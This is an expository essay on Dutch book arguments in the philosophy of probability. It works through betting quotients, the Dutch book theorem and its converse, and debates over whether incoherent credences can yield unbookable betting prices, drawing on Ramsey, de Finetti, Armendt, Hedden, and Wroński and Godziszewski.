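# Whether betting behaviour reveals all incoherence in degrees of belief

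## Credences, bets and the Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book is a finite set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers of probability use Dutch books to test degrees of belief. If the bets that look fair to a person, given her degrees of belief, together guarantee a loss, the fault presumably lies in those degrees of belief, since no outcome could have saved her. The test dates from Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) and Bruno de Finetti's work of the 1930s. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls such arguments the most famous justification for the thesis that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The origin of the name is obscure. Hájek mentions a story about canny Dutch merchants and actuaries but considers it speculative, while Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*,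 reports that bookmakers themselves use "dutch book" for a book that loses no matter what happens.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone could pass this test and still have incoherent degrees of belief. The mathematics behind the test covers betting prices, and much of the dispute concerns how much those prices reveal about what a person believes.

### Credences and the probability axioms

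A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number, usually from 0 to 1. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) gives two of his own, 70% that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% that his lottery ticket will win. Some combinations of credences look wrong whatever the evidence. Pettigrew's example is being more confident that someone is over six feet tall than that they are over five feet tall.

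The probability axioms are the general standard that such a person breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in this form:

- **Non-negativity.** No proposition has a credence below 0.
- **Normalization.** A tautology (a proposition true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it will not") has credence 1.
- **Finite additivity.** If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

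The case of the heights follows from these axioms. A person taller than five feet is either taller than six feet or over five feet but no more than six, and cannot be both. By additivity, the credence in "taller than five feet" is the sum of the credences in these two possibilities. Neither credence is negative, so the sum cannot be smaller than either one. The axioms also require the credences in a proposition and its negation to sum to 1, because the two cannot both be true and "one or the other" is a tautology.

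Credences that violate the axioms are *incoherent*. De Finetti, who identified credences with betting prices, instead called them incoherent if they were open to a Dutch book. On his usage, betting reveals all incoherence by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry therefore uses the word for violations of the axioms, and the question of whether betting reveals all incoherence is substantive only if we do the same.

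Normalization and additivity are more substantive axioms than non-negativity. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, holds that non-negativity is not a rule of rationality, because 0 is just the number we have chosen for the lowest possible credence. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the upper limit in the same way, and remarks that it is hard to call a belief of degree 7 irrational until somebody explains what it would be to have one. All three axioms also assume that a person's opinions amount to a single numerical function over a set of propositions, and that this set contains the negation of each member and the disjunction of any two. Hájek points out that Dutch book arguments take this assumption for granted and cannot establish it.

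### Bets, stakes and betting quotients

The buyer of a bet pays a *price* at the outset and collects the *stake* if the proposition turns out true. If it turns out false she collects nothing. Her *betting quotient* for the proposition is the price she treats as fair, divided by the stake. Someone who regards $3 as the fair price of a bet that pays $10 if it rains has a betting quotient of 0.3 for rain. For a quotient *q* and a stake *S*, the two sides come out as follows:

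| The proposition is | Buyer's net result | Seller's net result |
|---|---|---|
| true | *S* − *qS* | *qS* − *S* |
| false | −*qS* | *qS* |

"Fair" means that the person would take either side of the bet. Hájek explicitly assumes, to begin with, that the highest price at which she would buthe bet is also the lowest at which she would sell it. Selling a bet amounts to buying one on the opposite proposition, as an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. If she sells a one-dollar bet on rain for 30 cents, she gains 30 cents if the day is dry and loses 70 cents if it rains. Buying a one-dollar bet on a dry day for 70 cents has the same results.

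### One Dutch book in full

A supplement on Dutch books in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attached to its article on Bayesian epistemology, has the simplest example. A person has credence 0.51 in some claim and credence 0.51 in its negation. The two sum to 1.02, so she is incoherent. If she values a bet at its stake times her credence, she will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false.

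A bookmaker sells her both bets for a total of $1.02. The first pays $1 if the claim is true and the second pays $1 if it is false, so she gets back exactly $1 either way and loses two cents. With stakes of $100, she would lose $2.

If her credences had been 0.49 and 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought the bets from her instead. She would have received 98 cents for the pair and then owed a dollar on one of them, again losing two cents. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit by either buying or selling the pair unless the two quotients sum to 1.

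The bookmaker does not have to know anything about the claim, because her sure loss depends only on her two credences. Hájek notes that he could be a fool, or even a benefactor who sold her the bets by accident, and she would still lose. A bookmaker who knew whether the claim was true could win money from anyone, coherent or not, but the same bets would have lost him money had the facts been different.

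### The theorem

A set of betting quotients is *bookable* if there is a Dutch book at those quotients. By the Dutch book theorem, which generalises the example, any set of betting quotients that violates the probability axioms is bookable. The proof constructs a Dutch book for violations of each axiom.

A single bet can guarantee a loss for someone who violates either of two axioms. If her quotient for some proposition is −0.1, she will sell a one-dollar bet on it for minus ten cents, so she pays someone ten cents to take the bet and also owes a dollar if the proposition is true. If her quotient for a tautology is 0.9, she will sell for 90 cents a bet that must pay out a dollar, and if it is 1.1, she will buy that bet for $1.10.

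A Dutch book against someone who violates additivity uses three bets. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person whose betting quotients are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. A and B could be the victories of two horses in one race. Additivity requires 0.6 for "A or B", so her quotient for it is too low. The bookmaker sells her a one-dollar bet on A for 40 cents and one on B for 20 cents, and buys from her a one-dollar bet on "A or B" for 50 cents. She has paid 60 cents and received 50.

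| Outcome | Her bets on A and B return | She owes on "A or B" | Net result, with the ten cents already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| B wins | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| neither wins | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The book works because the two bets she bought have the same combined returns as the one she sold, but she paid more for them than she received for it. If her quotients are *x* for A, *y* for B and *z* for the disjunction, with *z* less than *x* + *y*, these three bets cost her *x* + *y* − *z* in every outcome. If *z* is greater than *x* + *y*, the bookmaker reverses all three bets and she loses *z* − *x* − *y*.

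### The converse

The theorem alone would not justify the axioms, because every possible set of betting quotients might be bookable, including those that obey the axioms. Hájek calls this a gaping loophole. He compares the reasoning to defending a rule on the grounds that people who break it will eventually die, when people who keep it will die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and Lehman independently closed the loophole by proving the converse Dutch book theorem, that if a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients loses in every case.

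A small example makes the result plausible. Suppose a person's betting quotients are 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation, and the bookmaker can choose any stakes, *S* on the claim and *T* on the negation. A negative stake means that the person sells the bet. If the claim is true, her net result is 0.4 × (*S* − *T*). If it is false, her net result is 0.6 × (*T* − *S*). Whenever one of these is negative, the other is positive, so no choice of stakes makes her lose in both cases.

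*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sketches the general proof, which uses expected values. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the quotients are themselves probabilities, they can serve as the weights, and every bet at its fair price then has an expected value of zero. The expected value of a finite set of bets is the sum of the expected values of its members, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected value of zero. If the set lost money in every case, its expected value would be an average of negative numbers and therefore negative, so the set cannot lose money in every case.

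Both theorems follow from a single geometric picture in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), which credits the idea to de Finetti. In this picture, a person's quotients are the coordinates of a point. For a claim and its negation, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false, and the points that obey the axioms are exactly those on the line segment between these two. With more propositions, the segment becomes a solid shape with the possible cases at its corners, and the points that obey the axioms are those in the shape, which are the weighted averages of the corners. The quotients (0.51, 0.51) lie just off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The step from the nearest point to the person's own is 0.01 in each coordinate, and these two amounts are the stakes of a Dutch book. They are equal positive stakes on the claim and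 its negation, as in the book the bookmaker sold her, but a hundredth of the size. If her point is on the segment or in the shape, there is no such step, and whatever the stakes, there is at least one case in which she does not lose.

*The Stubborn Non-probabilist* (Wroński and Godziszewski, 2017) states that betting quotients avoid a Dutch book of finitely many bets if and only if they form a probability function. With infinitely many bets, a bookmaker can also exploit quotients that violate countable additivity, the version of the additivity axiom for infinite lists of propositions.

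### From quotients to credences

The Dutch book theorem and its converse are about numbers that determine betting prices, whether or not those numbers represent anyone's beliefs. They would hold even if a machine had drawn the prices at random. The Dutch book *argument* is an attempt to show that incoherent credences are irrational, and the theorem is only one of its premises.

Pettigrew's 2018 paper sets out the argument in three steps. The first is what Pettigrew calls Ramsey's Thesis, or more plainly the *credence rule*: a bet is worth its stake times one's credence in the proposition. In his exact version, a person must buy the bet at any price below that value, must refuse it at any price above, and may do either when the price is equal. (A bookmaker can therefore charge the person in the 0.51 example 50.5 cents a bet. She must then buy both, and still loses a cent.) The second step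 is the Dutch book theorem. The third is the principle of rational choice that credences are irrational if they commit a person to a series of decisions that is certain to leave her worse off than another series open to her.

The 0.51 example also relies on the *package principle*, the easily overlooked assumption that a set of bets is acceptable whenever each bet in it is acceptable alone. The person found each bet acceptable by itself and was then taken to hold both. The Dutch book for additivity needs this principle, but the books against a negative quotient or a mispriced tautology do not, because each uses a single bet.

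So a person can accept the theorem but reject the argument. Wroński and Godziszewski begin their paper with a character who does this. He holds that fair betting quotients must obey the probability axioms, accepts the package principle, and is happy to bet on nearly anything, but he denies that his betting quotients are his credences. His position is consistent with the mathematics, so the argument against him has to rest on reasons for tying credences to bets. Ramsey and de Finetti both had such reasons, and de Finetti went as far as identifying the two.

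The finite test is complete for betting quotients, because a finite Dutch book exists if and only if the quotients violate the axioms. The test may still miss incoherence in the person's degrees of belief, which can differ from their betting quotients in three ways.

Different credences may yield the same prices. If people set prices by any rule other than the credence rule, two people could post identical, coherent betting quotients even though one of them has incoherent credences.

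The price a person would accept for a bet may also not match her credence, or there may be no such price. Hájek's examples include bets on propositions that nobody could ever verify or falsify, and bets that bring benefits or harms besides the money.

Coherence in a wider sense may require more than satisfying the axioms. One candidate for a further condition is the Principal Principle, roughly the norm that a person should defer to the objective chances when setting her credences. Someone who knows a coin is fair but has credence 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails still satisfies all three axioms. No finite set of bets at those betting quotients guarantees her a loss, though by the credence rule she would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns one dollar on heads and has an objective expected return of 50 cents.

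## The view that coherence is a matter of betting

On de Finetti's theory of probability, the betting test detects all incoherence. He defined credences as betting quotients, so two people with different credences must have different prices, and a person's credence must match her price. He required nothing for coherence except not being bookable. He also did not believe in objective chances, so in his view the person with credence 0.9 in heads is not ignoring any fact about the coin.

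His reason for the definition was operationalism, the doctrine that a quantity has meaning only through a procedure for measuring it. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, quotes him contrasting a definition of this kind with "verbal diarrhoea". The textbook chapter *Probabilism* compares the definition with one we might adopt for mass, on which an object has a mass of *n* kilograms just in case it balances against *n* copies of the standard kilogram. Similarly, we could stipulate that someone has credence 0.3 in rain just in case she would pay up to 30 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it rains.

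Suppose a woman insists that she has credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, but treats 50 cents as the fair price of a one-dollar bet on either. By de Finetti's definition her credences are 0.5 and 0.5, so she is coherent and is wrong about her own mind. Anyone who suspects that she is incoherent despite her bets has to reject the definition, and most philosophers now would. As Christensen points out, operationalism has lost its following, whether about length and temperature or about pain, intelligence and belief. A balance can be faulty, which would be impossible if an object's mass were defined as whatever the balance showed. Christensen still allows that betting can be a reliable way of measuring credences.

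### Ramsey's measurement by preference

Frank Ramsey had worked out a similar theory independently. In *Truth and Probability* he criticises John Maynard Keynes, who held that a single logical relation of probability connects any two propositions and fixes the correct degree of belief, so that anyone who had a different one in similar circumstances would be wrong. Ramsey looked instead for something he could measure in the believer. Money bets would measure degrees of belief only roughly, partly because people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". He therefore used preferences among gambles whose prizes can be anything the person values.

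Ramsey first looks for a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, and offers her two gambles on it. One gives her the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and the other swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the gambles, her credence in the proposition is 0.5. He then uses gambles on this proposition to build a scale of value. If she is indifferent between a third prize for certain and either of these gambles, the third prize's value to her is halfway between the values of the first two.

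Once Ramsey has a scale of value for an agent, he can measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between something worth 4 units for certain and a gamble worth 10 units if it rains and 1 if it does not. The sure thing is worth 3 units more than the gamble's worse outcome, and the better outcome is worth 9 units more than the worse one. Her credence in rain is therefore 3/9, or one third.

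Ramsey laid down axioms for preferences, such as transitivity (someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must also prefer *a* to *c*). He argued that anyone who satisfies these axioms has credences that obey the laws of probability, so a person whose credences break those laws also violates the axioms. He wrote that her choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which he called absurd. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against her.

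This result is only as strong as the axioms of preference. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, quotes Richard Jeffrey's admission that one axiom of his own later theory of the same kind "is there because we need it". A critic can also ask why the numbers that fit a person's preferences should count as her degrees of belief, and no theorem about preferences answers that. Ramsey himself soon dropped the psychological reading of his theory. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he took the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility (the value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He conceded there that we perhaps do so only approximately.

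### The book as an illustration

Later defenders emphasized the order of Ramsey's remarks. Brian Skyrms read Ramsey as locating the fault in the person's preferences before any bettor is involved. Skyrms described the laws of probability as "conditions for the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Armendt developed this reading, on which a Dutch book dramatizes an inconsistency and the lost money is incidental.

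The cruder reading condemns attitudes for the choices they lead to, without looking at the attitudes directly. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) calls this "by their fruits" reasoning, after the biblical test for false prophets. But an incoherent person may never suffer the loss, since she can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. She may even profit. If somebody buys both bets from the person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51, at 51 cents each, he pays her $1.02 and collects $1, so she gains two cents whatever happens.

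Armendt replies that objections like these apply to the story about betting, not to the situation it illustrates. The person who gains two cents has the same credences as the person who loses two cents, so any flaw in those credences is present in both cases. A large reward for being incoherent might make an irrational belief worth having, but the belief would still be irrational. On Armendt's view, the inconsistency is a flaw in a person's judgements, but she need not be crazy or blameworthy for having it.

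### One option at two prices

Armendt calls the flaw *divided-mind inconsistency*. A person is guilty of it if she gives "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. The race with two horses shows what he means. These are the returns on one-dollar bets, with the prices that the person in that example put on them:

| | Bet on A | Bet on B | Both bets together | Bet on "A or B" |
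|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| B wins | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| neither wins | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Her price | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.50 |

The pair of bets and the single bet on "A or B" pay the same in every outcome, so they are one option under two descriptions. She values it at 60 cents as a pair and at 50 cents as a single bet. If a bookmaker offers her a bet on A for 37 cents and a bet on B for 18, she buys both for a total of 55 cents, but if he offers her the single bet for 55 cents, she turns it down. Her choice already depends on the form of the offer, though no sure loss has occurred. To make money from her, the bookmaker sells her the option as a pair and buys it back as a single bet.

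Her price of 60 cents for the pair comes from the package principle, and Armendt is open about how much depends on this. His argument needs two equalities:

*value of the bet on A + value of the bet on B = value of the two together = value of the bet on "A or B"*

Consistency requires a person to accept the second equality, which has the same option on both sides, but not the first. Armendt imagines a man with $2 who needs $1 for the bus but would rather take a cab for $6. He would risk a dollar to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would take the same bet on five. He would not take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. The woman at the races could likewise value each bet as before but the pair at only 50 cents. Her credences would still violate additivity, but she would not give any option two values.

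Armendt answers by replacing the dollars with units of value, so that the cab ride and the walk home count among the payoffs. The bettor might still value the pair of bets at less than the two taken separately, because the pair exposes her to two losses at once. But then she should also value a single bet at less than twice as much when its stake doubles, which doubles her possible loss. Her quotient for one horse would then vary with the size of the bet, contrary to an assumption of the argument, that what a person believes does not depend on how much is at stake. Someone who objects on this ground is rejecting the whole idea of measuring belief by betting quotients.

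This is a good answer to the most natural reason for undervaluing the pair. As Armendt admits, it does not work against someone who errs in the other direction by valuing the bet on "A or B" at more than the sum of the other two, perhaps because she likes the better chance of winning. He can say only that critics have not shown such cases to be common, which is enough if the argument is meant to illustrate incoherence but not if it is meant to prove it.

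### Equal confidence in everything

In 2001 Susan Vineberg objected that incoherence need not involve conflicting evaluations, even if credences do guide choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of her cases is a person who is equally confident of every proposition. If this person's credence is always 0.5, she treats 50 cents as the fair price of any one-dollar bet, however the bet is described, so she never gives the same bet two values. Her credences in a claim and its negation also sum to 1, as the simplest test of coherence requires. But she is still bookable, because she will sell for 50 cents a bet that pays a dollar if it either rains or does not, and she is certain to lose 50 cents on it.

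A defender can find the second value outside the bets. In a note on tautologies, Armendt argues that a bet that pays $1 if a tautology is true is equivalent to a gift of $1. The equally confident person values the bet at 50 cents and presumably values the gift at a dollar. A different uniform credence would not help, because she would misprice the bet on the tautology at any credence except 1, and at 1 she would pay a dollar for a bet on a contradiction, which can never pay. The defender can also use the package principle, because the equally confident person would pay $1 in total for bets on A and on B but 50 cents for the equivalent bet on "A or B".

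Both answers depend on something besides her credences. The first depends on how she values a sure dollar, and the second on values adding up. Vineberg objects that the second requirement goes beyond having degrees of confidence in A, in B and in their disjunction. The first answer is also much more convincing for "rain or no rain" than for a theorem whose proof the person has never heard of.

Armendt does not claim that every violation of the axioms is a clear case of a divided mind. Someone with credence 1.2 in rain would pay $1.20 for a bet that returns at most a dollar. Armendt likens this to paying an unreliable arsonist to harm us, and he grants that the principle it violates may be more than a principle of consistency.

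The equally confident person in Vineberg's case fails the betting test, so the case does not show that the test misses any incoherence. It does cast doubt on one explanation of why failing matters. If bookable people need not value one thing in two ways, a defender has to say what else is wrong with them or rely on the further assumptions under which their prices conflict.

### Quotients that a person regards as fair

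Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to locate the inconsistency in a person's judgements rather than her choices. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person's credence is the betting quotient she *regards as fair*, whether or not she would take either side of the bet. Someone who refuses on principle to gamble can still judge that 30 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if it rains. Incoherent quotients guarantee one side a loss, so they cannot all be fair, but the incoherent person thinks they are. Her mistake looks much like believing several propositions that cannot all be true, which is the parallel with logic that Ramsey wanted.

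The Encyclopedia's entry raises several difficulties, including that a person could have credences without having the concept of a fair bet. She could also regard two bets as fair individually but not as a pair, so the case for additivity still needs the package principle.

In 1997 Patrick Maher objected to Howson and Urbach's account of fairness. They explain fairness in terms of advantage, which they treat as a basic notion so that they can avoid mentioning preference or utility. Maher argued that this does not work, and an example shows why it might not. Suppose a woman who needs her last $100 for rent considers betting it at even money on a fair coin landing heads. Neither side has an advantage in dollars. But losing $100 would hurt her far more than winning $100 would help her, so she could sensibly regard the bet as disadvantageous to her while having credence 0.5 in heads. So if advantage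 means dollars, people need not judge bets in the way the definition requires, and if it means value to the person, the definition depends on her preferences after all.

Christensen proposed a still weaker connection between credences and betting, in which a credence merely justifies a person in judging certain odds fair, other things being equal. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents" who value only money.

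### Credences as guides to action

A defender of the betting view could welcome Maher's conclusion and say that preferences keep coming up because credences exist to guide action. This suggests a more general argument, probably the best available, since it needs neither de Finetti's definition nor a willingness to bet on everything. A credence of 0.3 in a storm differs from a credence of 0.6 only in how much weight the person gives the possibility of a storm when deciding what to do, such as whether to carry an umbrella or take out a boat. If two people would make the same choices in every situation we could imagine, they give the storm the same weight, so their credences in it are the same. If someone's incoherence could never show in any choice, then some coherent person would choose exactly as she does. The two would therefore have the same credences, and the first person would be coherent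 after all.

Vineberg's equally confident person doesn't threaten this argument, because her incoherence shows when she sells a guaranteed dollar for 50 cents. The argument also doesn't reduce belief to actual betting. Armendt, whose claim is weaker, regards a credence as a disposition that influences deliberation, and he thinks bets are good guides to it usually, or under certain conditions, but not always.

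Christensen's deeper objection is that a person could strongly believe P without having the matching preference for a prize that she will win if P is true. Many philosophers identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and the effects of a belief include other beliefs as well as preferences. A strong belief in P, for example, normally goes with a strong belief in "P or Q". Anyone who criticises people for violating the laws of probability has to admit that this connection can fail, since otherwise there would be nobody to criticise. If it can fail, then presumably the connection between belief and preference can fail too.

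Christensen also imagines beings that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", its beliefs would surely be faulty, even though it makes no choices that could reveal the fault. A defender of this view might answer that the being would choose inconsistently if it came to have preferences. Christensen thinks it is a strain to call that the ultimate problem with its beliefs, and he seems right, since they are faulty before it has any preferences.

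She would do better to ask what makes the being more confident of P. The answer could be how its beliefs respond to evidence and affect one another. That seems enough to settle which of two propositions it is more confident of, and if so, the general argument is too strong as it stands. It is much less clear that anything in such a being could make its credence 0.51 rather than 0.52. Differences that small may require the link with choice.

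Even if the general argument is sound, it establishes less than de Finetti's definition did. It implies that any incoherence would show in some choice, but if the person doesn't price bets by the credence rule, that choice need not be part of a Dutch book.

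## Incoherent credences that produce coherent bets

In *Incoherence without exploitability*, Hedden (2013) argued that a person with incoherent credences can still price every bet sensibly and avoid any Dutch book. His objection to the credence rule would hold even for someone who bets on everything and values only money. He argued that, under the ordinary theory of rational choice, an incoherent person should often pay a different price from the one the rule sets, and that some incoherent people who follow the theory cannot be Dutch-booked.

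### What the credence rule assumes about negations

By the credence rule, a one-dollar bet on rain is worth 30 cents to someone with credence 0.3 in rain. The usual justification treats the 30 cents as an average of what the bet might return. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for instance, a £1 bet pays the buyer £1 with probability *x* and nothing with probability 1 − *x*, so its expected payoff is *x* × £1 + (1 − *x*) × £0 = £*x*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar formula, weighting the losing case by 1 minus the quotient for the winning case.

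But the weight of the losing case should be the person's credence that it will not rain. That credence equals 1 − *x* only if she satisfies *negation coherence*, the condition that one's credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1. Negation coherence follows from normalization and additivity, so an argument for the axioms that relies on it is partly circular.

The assumption matters once the buyer has to pay. She pays the price whether she wins or loses, so if she weighs outcomes by her credences, she has to count the price twice, weighted once by her credence in rain and once by her credence in no rain. The assumption seems to make no difference in the textbook's sum because the second term there is zero whatever its weight.

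Pruss (2014) works through the case of someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. To her, a ticket that pays $10 if the proposition is true is worth 0.6 × $10, or $6, so by the credence rule she should buy it for $5.50. But she pays the $5.50 whether the proposition is true or false, so her expected cost is (0.6 × $5.50) + (0.6 × $5.50), or $6.60. On this calculation, the ticket costs more than it is worth to her, and she should not buy it. The problem is easy to miss because a coherent person's two credences sum to 1, which makes the expected cost of a sure $5.50 payment exactly $5.50.

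Negation coherence is weaker than the probability axioms, since a person can satisfy it while violating additivity elsewhere. So Wroński and Godziszewski do not claim that the Dutch book argument simply assumes its conclusion. But someone who doubts the axioms has no reason to grant negation coherence.

### The price by expected utility

Hedden replaces the credence rule with the *expected-utility rule*, on which a bet is worth the sum of its outcomes' values, each weighted by one's credence in that outcome. This rule is the general theory of how beliefs and values should guide action, applied to bets. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Hedden calls the weighting of outcomes "a very intuitive proposal" that "applies even in the context of incoherent credences".

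The objection has some merit, because if a person's weights sum to 0.8, the weighted total is not an average and should not be read as an amount of money. But she only has to compare the total for taking the bet with the total for refusing it. If she refuses, she gains and loses nothing in either case, so that total is zero whatever her credences are. The money she starts with does not change the comparison either. If she already has $10, both totals rise by $10 times the sum of her two credences.

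The fair price now follows from a short calculation. Write *b*(A) for her credence in a proposition A and *b*(¬A) for her credence in its negation. If she buys a one-dollar bet on A at a price of *q* dollars, she gains 1 − *q* if A is true and loses *q* if A is false. The price is fair if she expects neither a gain nor a loss:

*b*(A) × (1 − *q*) − *b*(¬A) × *q* = 0

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q* × (*b*(A) + *b*(¬A)) = *b*(A), and so

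*q*(A) = *b*(A) / (*b*(A) + *b*(¬A))

Wroński and Godziszewski call this the betting quotient that her credences *induce*. It is her credence in A divided by the sum of her credences in A and its negation. If that sum is 1, the quotient equals her credence in A, and the expected-utility rule agrees with the credence rule. If the sum is neither 1 nor 0, the quotient still exists but usually differs from the credence. Two people who both have credence 0.3 in rain can therefore pay different prices for a one-dollar bet on it. One of them, with credence 0.7 in no rain, will pay 30 cents, while the other, with credence 0.3 in no rain, will pay 50.

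The induced quotients for a proposition and its negation sum to 1, because each is one credence's share of the two credences' total. So the simplest Dutch book, in which a bookmaker trades bets on both sides of one question, never works against someone who prices bets this way. Someone with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 has quotients of 0.5 and 0.5. If a bookmaker offers her a one-dollar bet for 51 cents, her expected result is 0.51 × 0.49 − 0.51 × 0.51, a loss of about one cent, so she declines. The expected-utility rule thus gives her a reason to post a price of 50 cents while keeping her credences.

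### Credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain

In Pettigrew's example, Cináed is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 20% confident that it will not. By the credence rule, one-dollar bets on the two outcomes are worth 60 cents and 20 cents to him. A bookmaker could buy both bets from him for 80 cents and make a certain profit of 20 cents.

Under the expected-utility rule, his betting quotients are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for rain and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a dry day. He is three times as confident of rain as of a dry day, and these quotients give the same odds of three to one.

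The two rules therefore conflict about some offers. Suppose somebody offers Cináed $65 for a bet on which he must pay out $100 if it rains. By the credence rule he has to sell, since he receives $65 for something worth $60. By the expected-utility rule he should refuse:

| Cináed sells the $100 bet on rain for | Weighted result if it rains | Weighted result if it is dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
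| $65 | 0.6 × −$35 = −$21 | 0.2 × $65 = $13 | −$8 |
| $75 | 0.6 × −$25 = −$15 | 0.2 × $75 = $15 | $0 |
| $80 | 0.6 × −$20 = −$12 | 0.2 × $80 = $16 | $4 |

If his credence in a contradiction is 0 and his credence in a tautology is 1, his quotients for them are also 0 and 1, and all four of his quotients obey the axioms. By the converse Dutch book theorem, no finite set of bets at these prices loses money both if it rains and if it doesn't. A coherent person with credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would post the same prices, as would someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.1, so the prices reveal the ratio between a person's two credences but not their size.

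### Which incoherent credences escape

Cináed has opinions about only one question, which makes it easy for him to avoid a Dutch book. Wroński and Godziszewski proved a theorem that covers any finite number of possible cases. They assume that the person's credences in a proposition and its negation never sum to 0, since otherwise the formula has no answer. Her induced quotients then obey the probability axioms, and so protect her from every Dutch book, if and only if her credences meet three conditions:

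1. Her credence in a contradiction is 0.
2. For every proposition A, *b*(A) × *b*(¬A) is at least 0.
3. For any A and B that cannot both be true, the induced quotient for "A or B" is the sum of the induced quotients for A and for B. In terms of credences,
*b*(A or B) / (*b*(A or B) + *b*(neither)) = *b*(A) / (*b*(A) + *b*(¬A)) + *b*(B) / (*b*(B) + *b*(¬B)).

The condition on contradictions ensures that she prices a tautology correctly. Her quotient for a tautology is her credence in it divided by the sum of her credences in the tautology and in a contradiction. If the contradiction gets 0, the quotient is 1, whether her credence in the tautology is 1, 0.9 or 2. Wroński and Godziszewski consider this an improvement on the traditional argument, by which a person could apparently lose money for representing certainty with 2 instead of 1, though the choice of number is only a convention. The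 condition still excludes Vineberg's equally confident person, whose credence of 0.5 in contradictions makes her misprice tautologies by either rule.

The condition on products rules out credences of opposite signs in a proposition and its negation. Anyone whose credences all lie between 0 and 1 meets it automatically. If a person had credences of 0.5 in A and −0.1 in its negation, her quotient for A would be 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so she would pay $1.25 for a bet that returns at most $1.

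Additivity is by far the hardest condition for the quotients to satisfy. Cináed's quotients satisfy it automatically, because his only incompatible possibilities are rain and no rain, and their shares sum to 1 whatever his credences are. With three or more possible cases, a person's shares for different propositions come from different totals, but they must still be additive.

### A recipe for unbookable incoherence

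The theorem implies that we can take any probability function, multiply its values for a proposition and that proposition's negation by the same non-zero number, and get credences that induce the original probabilities as betting quotients. The number may be different for each such pair. It cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction that gives the betting quotient.

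Every set of credences that meets the three conditions can be constructed this way. The person's induced quotients form the probability function, and the sum of her credences in a proposition and its negation is the multiplier for that pair. She is coherent only if all the multipliers are 1.

This leaves a lot of room for incoherence. Ten possible cases make 1,024 propositions, or 512 pairs of a proposition and its negation, each with its own multiplier. Nine numbers fix a probability function over ten cases, and a person's betting prices reveal all nine but none of the 512 multipliers.

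Three cases are enough to produce credences that look badly wrong. Suppose a woman is wondering how tall a stranger is and distinguishes three cases. In *w*1 he is no more than five feet tall, in *w*2 he is over five feet but not over six, and in *w*3 he is over six feet. We start with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which are the quotients in one of Wroński and Godziszewski's examples. We then multiply the values for *w*1 and its negation, "*w*2 or *w*3", by 0.54 and leave the others unchanged.

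| Proposition | Starting probability | Multiplier | Her credence | Her betting quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five feet or under (*w*1) | 1/6 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| over five feet (*w*2 or *w*3) | 5/6 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 5/6 |
| over five but not over six (*w*2) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| not in that range (*w*1 or *w*3) | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| over six feet (*w*3) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| six feet or under (*w*1 or *w*2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

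She has credence 0.45 that the stranger is over five feet tall and credence 0.5 that he is over six. Pettigrew used this combination as an example of credences that are wrong whatever the evidence. Yet her prices for single bets don't reveal this incoherence. She will pay about 83 cents for a one-dollar bet on "over five feet" and 50 cents for one on "over six feet", which is the right way round. She also avoids the inconsistency that Armendt looked for, putting two prices on one option. Separate bets on *w*2 and *w*3 cost her about 33 cents and 50 cents, the same in total as the single bet on "over five feet".

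This case is stronger evidence against the betting test than Cináed's. If his credence in tautologies were 0.8 instead of 1, a defender of the test could say that he was coherent but used a scale on which 0.8 means certainty. Dividing all his credences by 0.8 would then turn them into probabilities. No change of scale would make the woman's credences coherent, because they are in the wrong order and rescaling preserves order.

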